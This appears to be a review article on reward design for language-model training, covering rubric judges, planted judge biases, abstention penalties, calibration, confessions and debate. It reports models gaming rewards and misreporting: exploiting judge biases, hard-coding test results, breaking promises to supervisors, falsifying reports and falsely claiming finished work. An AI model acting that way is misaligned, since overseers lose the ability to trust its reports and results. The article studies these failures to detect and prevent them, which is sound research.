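GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The most common specific error, at 32.9 percent, was overlooking one part of a criterion that combined several requirements. Rubric writers could easily prevent many of these oversights by giving each requirement its own criterion. Preventing the other errors requires a more precise judge or criteria that specify what the answer must state.

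### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Even a perfect judge would reward only what the rubric covers. To test whether the rubrics left out anything important, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. The next table gives their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

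| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings partly reflect the judges' instructions, which were to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge with different instructions might value completeness more. No doctors compared the two models' answers, though the reading experiment with three-minute judgments suggested that a convincing answer can mislead people too. The lower rating for factual correctness is more worrying than the one for conciseness, because an incorrect medical claim is a fault under almost any instructions.

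The way the rubrics are weighted may explain this. In a language model's classification of 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, 90.2 percent of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Only 8.6 percent was on absence-based criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content. It is much easier for rubric writers to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. A rubric weighted towards presence favours longer answers with more claims, much as the recall-only checker favoured padded explanations.

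The trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters, up from 2,086. The share of presence-based criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to meeting these criteria (−0.01). The additional errors therefore seem to come more from the number of claims than from a higher error rate, but a patient who acts on an incorrect claim could still be harmed.

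This part of the evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a second model on rubrics with more penalties, so something else about the training could have made the answers longer. A judge that scored answers higher for being long would produce much the same pattern.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers can test a particular bias directly if they put it there themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One judge scores each answer by the rubric, and a second looks for a chosen feature. The training reward is

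$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, a tone with phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the reward rises without any improvement in the rubric score.

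They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two tasks, medical conversations from HealthBench and general instruction following. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the medical results. Exploitation starts at the step where the gap between the two scores and the use of the feature both pass set thresholds.

| Training reward | Exploitation starts at step | HealthBench score |
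|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.8 |
| Rubric score alone | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| Bonus for particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The model took longest to exploit the self-praise bias, but that bias did the most damage and left the model worse than it was before training. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed the problem.

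Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how each feature correlated with answer quality early in training. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, so the rubric score initially discouraged it. Features that were about as common or more common in good answers spread sooner. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only six successful cases. Once exploitation began, its speed also depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. The fixed format spread slowly in the instruction-following task, and the model produced it only 66 percent of the time even when asked directly.

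CHERRL makes exploitation easier to see than it would be in practice, where developers don't normally know which feature their judge favours. Its supposedly unbiased score also comes from a model judge with unknown biases.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation without seeing the separate scores. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and tests it on more answers. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its better version was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one by one missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the comparison doesn't measure how often either method raises false alarms.

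### Better judges and better rubrics

A stronger judge is the best-tested remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it greatly reduced how often the judge gave credit wrongly. Overall quality, which GPT-5.4 rated without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But each setting had only one training run, and the stronger judge costs much more to use. A program can replace the judge for parts of an answer that have a definite result, such as a dose calculation. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used programs for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and did better than with either alone.

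Using the policy as its own judge saves money but can fail badly. When Dash and colleagues trained one model to both write and check answers, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its instruction-following score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent. Accurate labels for some judgments, repeated votes and a penalty for approving doubtful answers stopped this, but the best version reached only 77.0 percent, well below what separate judges achieved.

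Negative criteria would directly address the lack of penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing them but haven't done so. They found a smaller loss of quality on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5 percent of their weight on absence-based criteria. But they tested the same trained model there and never trained it on the HealthBench rubrics, so the result isn't evidence that penalties work. The overall rating given without a rubric also fell less on HealthBench, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's criteria can't have influenced that rating, so the questions themselves must account for some of the difference.

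A criterion that fails an answer for any incorrect medical statement discourages extra claims least in the longest answers, where padding is already worst. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims passes 60 percent of the time, and one with 30 claims passes 21 percent of the time. An eleventh claim lowers the chance of passing by 3 percentage points, but a thirty-first lowers it by only 1. Deducting the same amount for every incorrect claim would discourage each added claim equally, provided that the judge can find the errors.

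Developers can also revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that compare pairs of answers to find missing criteria, and Wang and colleagues consider such rubrics helpful, but neither study tested them. Revision suits omissions that nobody can foresee. In the medical run, judges working without the rubric could have pointed out the padding at an early checkpoint, and the developer could have added a criterion against it. But each revision changes the reward, so scores from before and after it aren't comparable, and the developer still needs a fixed outside measure to know whether the answers are improving.

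In the version of rubric training that did best in Gunjal and colleagues' study, a judge reads the rubric and then gives an overall score. This might also help with omissions, because the judge can mark an answer down for a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only with weighted criteria, so they did not test whether an overall score would have prevented the loss of quality.

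### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

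$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big],$$

where $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average without it. If these are −0.5 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

The method works because the model can already meet many of the criteria when given them. With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice what any weak-judge checkpoint scored without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are therefore a useful target, and their quality stayed high throughout training.

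In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked midway through training, while the judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. Stopping at the gap's peak in the medical run would have avoided a small later fall in the panel's reward, from 0.38 to 0.36, but most of the difference between the weak and strong judges would have remained.

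The gap also can't measure what the rubric omits, because its target is answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. By then, judges working without the rubric preferred the original model.

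## Factual answers and self-reports: rewarding what only the model knows

A judge with a rubric can check what an answer to the warfarin question contains, but can't tell from the answer how sure the model was or whether it invented a detail to fill a gap. One approach is to have the model report this itself, and to design the reward so that a true report earns the most. This works better for confidence than for misconduct, because a checker can compare stated confidence with how often the answers turn out to be right.

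### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame such errors on the way developers score models. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring.

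Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. The grader picks a confidence threshold $t$ and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Answering at 60 percent confidence then yields −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain, and answering at 80 percent yields +0.2. Accuracy scoring would pay 0.6 and 0.8 for the same two answers.

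Stating the threshold matters because no single penalty suits every use. A model given the threshold can answer a quiz question with less confidence than it would need for a question about drug doses.

### How a penalty can silence a model

Kalai and colleagues proposed the penalty mainly for benchmarks. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that using it as a training reward is riskier. Suppose a policy answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal score and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The training gradient for $v$ contains the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The gradient of the usual drift penalty contains the same factor.

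A policy doesn't learn a separate $v$ for every question. If its average accuracy is below $t$, answering everything loses reward, and the fastest way to improve is to answer less often on all questions. The policy then stops answering easy questions along with hard ones. By then the factor is close to zero, so neither the reward nor the drift penalty can quickly restore the good answers. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

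Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 questions that it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and it recovered on only some of the questions, after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose reward, and they required the model's first word to show whether it was answering or refusing. They didn't test refusals in ordinary prose.

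A second study supports the condition about average accuracy. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that got about 70 percent of school arithmetic problems right. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above a threshold of about 90 percent confidence, the model ended up claiming ignorance almost every time in both runs. In the single run with a threshold of about 75 percent, the model kept answering. A developer could therefore start with a threshold near the model's current accuracy and raise it as the model improves.

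Group-relative scoring can also erase the effect of the penalty's size. If 15 of 16 attempts abstain and one answers, the lone answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The effective confidence threshold for answering becomes 50 percent, so training encourages answers at 60 percent confidence even if the penalty was set to discourage answers below 75 percent.

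Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, kept abstention as a choice and changed the training objective instead. They pay 1 for success, $c$ for a safe fallback such as abstaining and 0 for an error, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule rescaled, with $c$ equal to $t$. In a maze where an agent could try for the goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square, standard training gave up on the goal at every tested $c$ of 0.3 or more. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

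$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error on a given task. The first logarithm falls without limit as successes disappear, so a rare success gets a large weight.

Suppose $c$ is 0.4 and 16 attempts include one success, 12 fallbacks and three errors. The average plain reward is 0.36, so standard training reinforces all 12 fallbacks because they score slightly above average. Under GracefulRL, the fallbacks are below average, and training reinforces only the success. If no attempt had succeeded, GracefulRL would still have favoured the fallbacks over the errors.

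On AIME, a set of contest mathematics problems, the most cautious setting ($c = 0.8$) cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of attempts and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. These figures imply that at least about a third of the model's remaining answers were wrong, which is a lot for a policy that should answer only when it is more than 80 percent confident. The logarithms may partly explain this. If a policy solves a task with probability $q$ whenever it tries, its best strategy under GracefulRL is to try every time when $q$ is at least $c$, and with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$ when $q$ is lower. With $c$ at 0.8, a policy that would solve a task only once in ten tries should still try 22 percent of the time, whereas under the plain reward it should never try.

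### Making honest confidence the best report

Another option is to require an answer to every question, along with a stated confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward then needs care. If a right answer earned $q$ and a wrong one cost $q$, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right would do best by claiming certainty. A proper scoring rule is one under which the true probability gets the best expected score. The Brier score, a common example, charges the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected charge is

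$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The reported probability $q$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$. If the true probability is 60 percent, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60 percent, 0.33 for reporting 90 percent and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

The second term creates a loophole because it disappears when the answer is certain to be wrong. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it gives its best answer and reports 30 percent confidence, but nothing if it gives an absurd answer with zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. The expected reward for honest confidence is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which always rises with $p$.

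Adding a point for correctness does not repair every proper rule. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit, so even with the added point, the honest model at 30 percent expects −0.31, less than the zero it would earn for the absurd answer. Che and colleagues point to a weakness in the Brier version too. Its expected reward, $p^2$, is almost flat near zero, so improving from 5 to 10 percent accuracy adds less than 0.01, compared with 0.05 under accuracy scoring. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term, and they gave it twice as much.

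Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns show average results across six other sets of questions.

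| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions, however, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Low calibration error also doesn't mean that users can tell good answers from bad ones, since a model that reported 62 percent confidence for every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the trained model reported higher confidence in the right one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

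Che and colleagues prefer this approach to penalties because the model never learns to stay silent. A developer applies the threshold only after training and can change it without retraining. Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics with two small models, and GracefulRL had more successes at lower error rates than Damani and colleagues' method with a confidence cut-off. This result is evidence against removing abstention from training, but the developers of one of the methods ran the comparison, and it covers only one kind of task.

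Both approaches need a checker that has the right answer. If the checker makes mistakes, the model scores best by reporting the probability that the checker will accept its answer. The introduction's checker, for example, accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right therefore does best under the Brier score by reporting 52 percent.

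### A verdict that no test can confirm

Some claims can't be checked even after the fact. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails. If a program confirmed the failure, the model received a reward of $r$. No set of tests can confirm the answer "correct", so they gave that answer a reward of $b$ without checking it.

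A model that calls a buggy program correct always receives a reward of $b$. If it looks for a failing input instead, it receives $r$ with probability $p$, so honesty earns more on average only if $pr > b$. One coding model found a valid failing input in 73.5 percent of its attempts, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict. Across seven sets of experiments, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in general bluffing.

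Rewarding bugs much more caused the opposite error. With $pr/b$ at 3, two coding models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. At 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting training with a high ratio, so that the model gets better at finding proof, and then lowering the ratio.

They also examined models that had collapsed into bluffing on a simpler logic task. Before reward training, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true cases from false ones. After the collapse, the probe still ranked a true case above a false one 92 to 99 percent of the time. The models still represented the distinction but had stopped reporting it, which is a reason to ask for it separately from the answer.

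### Confessions

OpenAI's Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confession, a separate report after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the confession's reward as depending only on honesty, not on how well the model did the task. It also reports that the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour (low false negative rates).

The reason for separate rewards is clearest when a model hard-codes a test result. Suppose the shortcut earns 1 for the answer, and a report that the judge considers honest earns another 1. If admitting the shortcut cancelled the answer's reward, the model would earn a total of 1 for an admission. It would earn 2 for a denial if the judge missed the lie and 1 if the judge caught it, so lying would never be worse. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 1 for its answer either way. An admission adds 1, and a denial adds 1 only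 if the judge misses the lie.

This arrangement makes shortcuts visible without discouraging them. A developer who excludes every run containing an admission from the training data links the two rewards again, because the model then loses credit for its answer by admitting a shortcut. It is safer to use the admissions to find and fix loopholes for later training.

Evidence from code training shows another drawback of combining them. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two penalties for cheating, one based on a self-report score and the other on a detector trained on behaviour. Both kept cheating to about 1 percent late in training. But the self-report penalty reduced the reward for honest programs that passed by an average of 0.6 units, later rising to 0.75, while the detector penalty barely reduced it. Honest passes were also less common with the self-report penalty (16.8 against 21.5 percent),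 though that difference could be due to chance.

Rewarding the answer and the confession separately doesn't fully separate the two behaviours, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* notes that honesty training could in theory make the model worse at its main task. It puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that are inactive while the model writes its answer.

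### What the confession's judge can't find

The main objection to confessions is that someone has to judge whether they are honest. A judge who can't detect a shortcut can't penalise the model for denying it, so the model may learn to confess only what the judge could have found. If an installer discards its error messages, for example, a judge who sees only the log would accept a report that nothing went wrong.

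Suppose the judge catches a false denial with probability $d$ and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability $f$. If an accepted report earns a reward of 1, admitting earns $1-f$ on average and denying earns $1-d$. Admitting earns the higher reward only if $d$ is larger than $f$. A judge who catches 2 percent of false denials and disbelieves 5 percent of true admissions would train the model to lie, even with separate rewards. Disbelief is a real risk when misconduct is well hidden, because the judge can't confirm that it happened.

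Supporters can reply that honesty may carry over from cases the judge can check to cases it can't. *Split Personality Training* cites Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. In adversarial tests, those models also admitted to hidden objectives that their training had not covered. This is encouraging, but admitting something under direct questioning is different from volunteering something nobody suspects.

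Asking a model for a report without training it to give one seems to achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a single scenario, in which the prompt requested a structured record alongside the answer, and the record mirrored the answer's account. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had agents assess the validity of each of their machine-learning experiments before submitting their work. The agents hacked the reward in 56.3 percent of runs with this step and 55.6 percent without it.

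### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whether honesty carries over depends partly on whether the model has learned to be honest or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards honesty. An experiment by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separates them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changes (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, July 2026).

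They wrote thousands of synthetic documents and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers didn't state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. Giving the grader and leadership conflicting preferences also rules out the possibility that the model follows the grader only because it assumes everyone else wants the same thing.

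In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then attempt a coding task it couldn't complete without that tool. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

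| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so the rise from 9 to 87 percent doesn't mean that the documents taught the model to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, but learning that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

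Further tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as its training went on, but its behaviour changed much less when two other authorities disagreed. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The method also gave sensible results on most models that the researchers had trained to favour a known authority. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards followed the grader more than the original did, with the gap between its two copies rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

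*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, concludes that a model that follows its grader can score well on an honesty test, so a good score doesn't show how it will behave when it expects no grader. It also concludes that training against dishonesty may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward in that situation. The experiment supports these concerns for unfinished versions of one model, and it doesn't measure how much safety training would have helped.

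The results are partly encouraging for confessions. The late checkpoint was the most honest of the four cases when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a reward for honest reports can have a strong effect. But if the model is doing what it thinks its grader rewards, that effect may disappear when it thinks the judge can't find out the truth. A developer could test this by planting shortcuts in training tasks and hiding the evidence of some from the confession's judge. If the model admits the visible shortcuts much more often than the hidden ones, it has learned to confess what it expects the judge to find.

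## Alignment research that no one can fully check

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Some developers hope to hand much of this work to AI agents, which would study each new model before its release. Training such an agent requires a reward, but there is no stored answer against which to check its most important conclusion, that a model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

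### Hard-to-supervise tasks

In one plan, people and AI agents study the next model together and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy the model, which then helps assess its successor.

Some parts of alignment research are easy to check, such as whether an experiment's code runs. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for a good result. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people struggle to define what makes a picture show a bus, but they rarely misjudge whether one does. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. An agent trained on rewards based on that judgement learns the same flaws.

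One alignment task that no one can fully check is inferring from a test result how a model will behave outside the test. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Another such task is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate.

Alignment papers can all report their results correctly and still lead a reader to greatly underestimate the chance that a model is scheming, if they rely on the same uncertain theory. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. A reader who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent would put the chance of scheming at about one in 1,000. But suppose the theory of how models behave that all ten rely on has a 20 percent chance of being wrong,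 and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce these results as readily as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about one in six, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would hardly lower it.

### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, until they gave up the idea because of experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because developers may release a dangerous model based on a false assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

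Errors in automated research may be harder to spot for five reasons. Training on reviewers' approval discourages the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is in a test. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. They can produce so much research that nobody notices which results depend on one another. Eventually they may also use arguments that no person can follow.

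Training an agent on reviewers' approval can make review much less informative without increasing the number of undetected errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training removes 81 of those 90, reviewers will catch only 9 of the remaining 19, but they will still miss 10, as before. The number they miss grows only if training also makes the undetected kind of error more common, as seems to have happened when student programmers accepted more wrong programs after a model was trained than before.

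The evidence from current models is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are easy to catch today. The figures are evidence that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but not that reviewers miss it.

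### Ten failures with benchmarks

Some alignment research is much easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents at a time worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. They used each method they proposed to train small open models for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

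Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on benchmark $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90, 10 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 37 percent but a geometric mean of 21 percent. One that closes 30 percent on all three gets 30 percent either way, so the geometric mean favours it. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting value scored zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

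For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing improved behaviour in almost every setting of Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

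Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the agents and their reviewer may miss the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of correlation.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

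People had already done the parts of this research that are hardest to supervise. They had chosen the failures, defined the behaviour to measure and validated the benchmarks. No agent had to decide whether a better score meant a deployed model would be safe. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason, and caution that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

### Two papers their reviewers rejected

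In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no benchmark to optimise. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the agents' answers. The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The second, which has less to do with alignment, was about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question.

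The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the experts' own early ideas, and dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The second agent tried a few detection signals, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met its agent's own standard. A second attempt at the detection question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, used up its budget but had many of the same faults.

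Two questions are a small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's core team includes known sceptics of runaway self-improvement. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. This may have pushed them towards claiming a result, as can happen with accuracy scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know".

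The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, which suggests that frequent, reliable scores matter a great deal, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The rejections don't confirm the more serious fear of Bowkis and colleagues, because experts found the faults easily and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

### How debate is supposed to help

One way to strengthen the evaluator on harder tasks is to divide the work into parts it can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a second model to find the part that needs checking. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward.

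Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. If one debater repeatedly splits the disputed part in half and the other chooses the half that contains the error, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. The judge then has to check only that step.

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the error. A dishonest debater may build an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover divides a claim into subclaims and an estimator judges how probable they are. The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it finds a stable division into subclaims that the models can solve. Even when the division is unstable, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation.

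A division is stable, roughly, if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each is 99 percent likely, the conclusion is 37 percent likely. If each is 99.9 percent likely, the conclusion is 90 percent likely. An estimator would need to be extremely precise to judge this argument, so the prover has to find a more stable one. The guarantee doesn't establish that such an argument exists for every true claim.

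Safety assessments fit this scheme poorly. If the 100 subclaims were either all true or all false, the conclusion would be 99 percent likely instead of 37 percent. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, say that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to account for such dependence. Some subclaims would also remain matters of judgement, such as how far results from a weak model apply to a strong one. The researchers still consider division useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true of alignment research.

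### Debate in practice

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested debate as a training reward. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human judges.) The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve contest-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. If a fraction $r$ of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the model earned $r$ as solver and $1-r$ as critic. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

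| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

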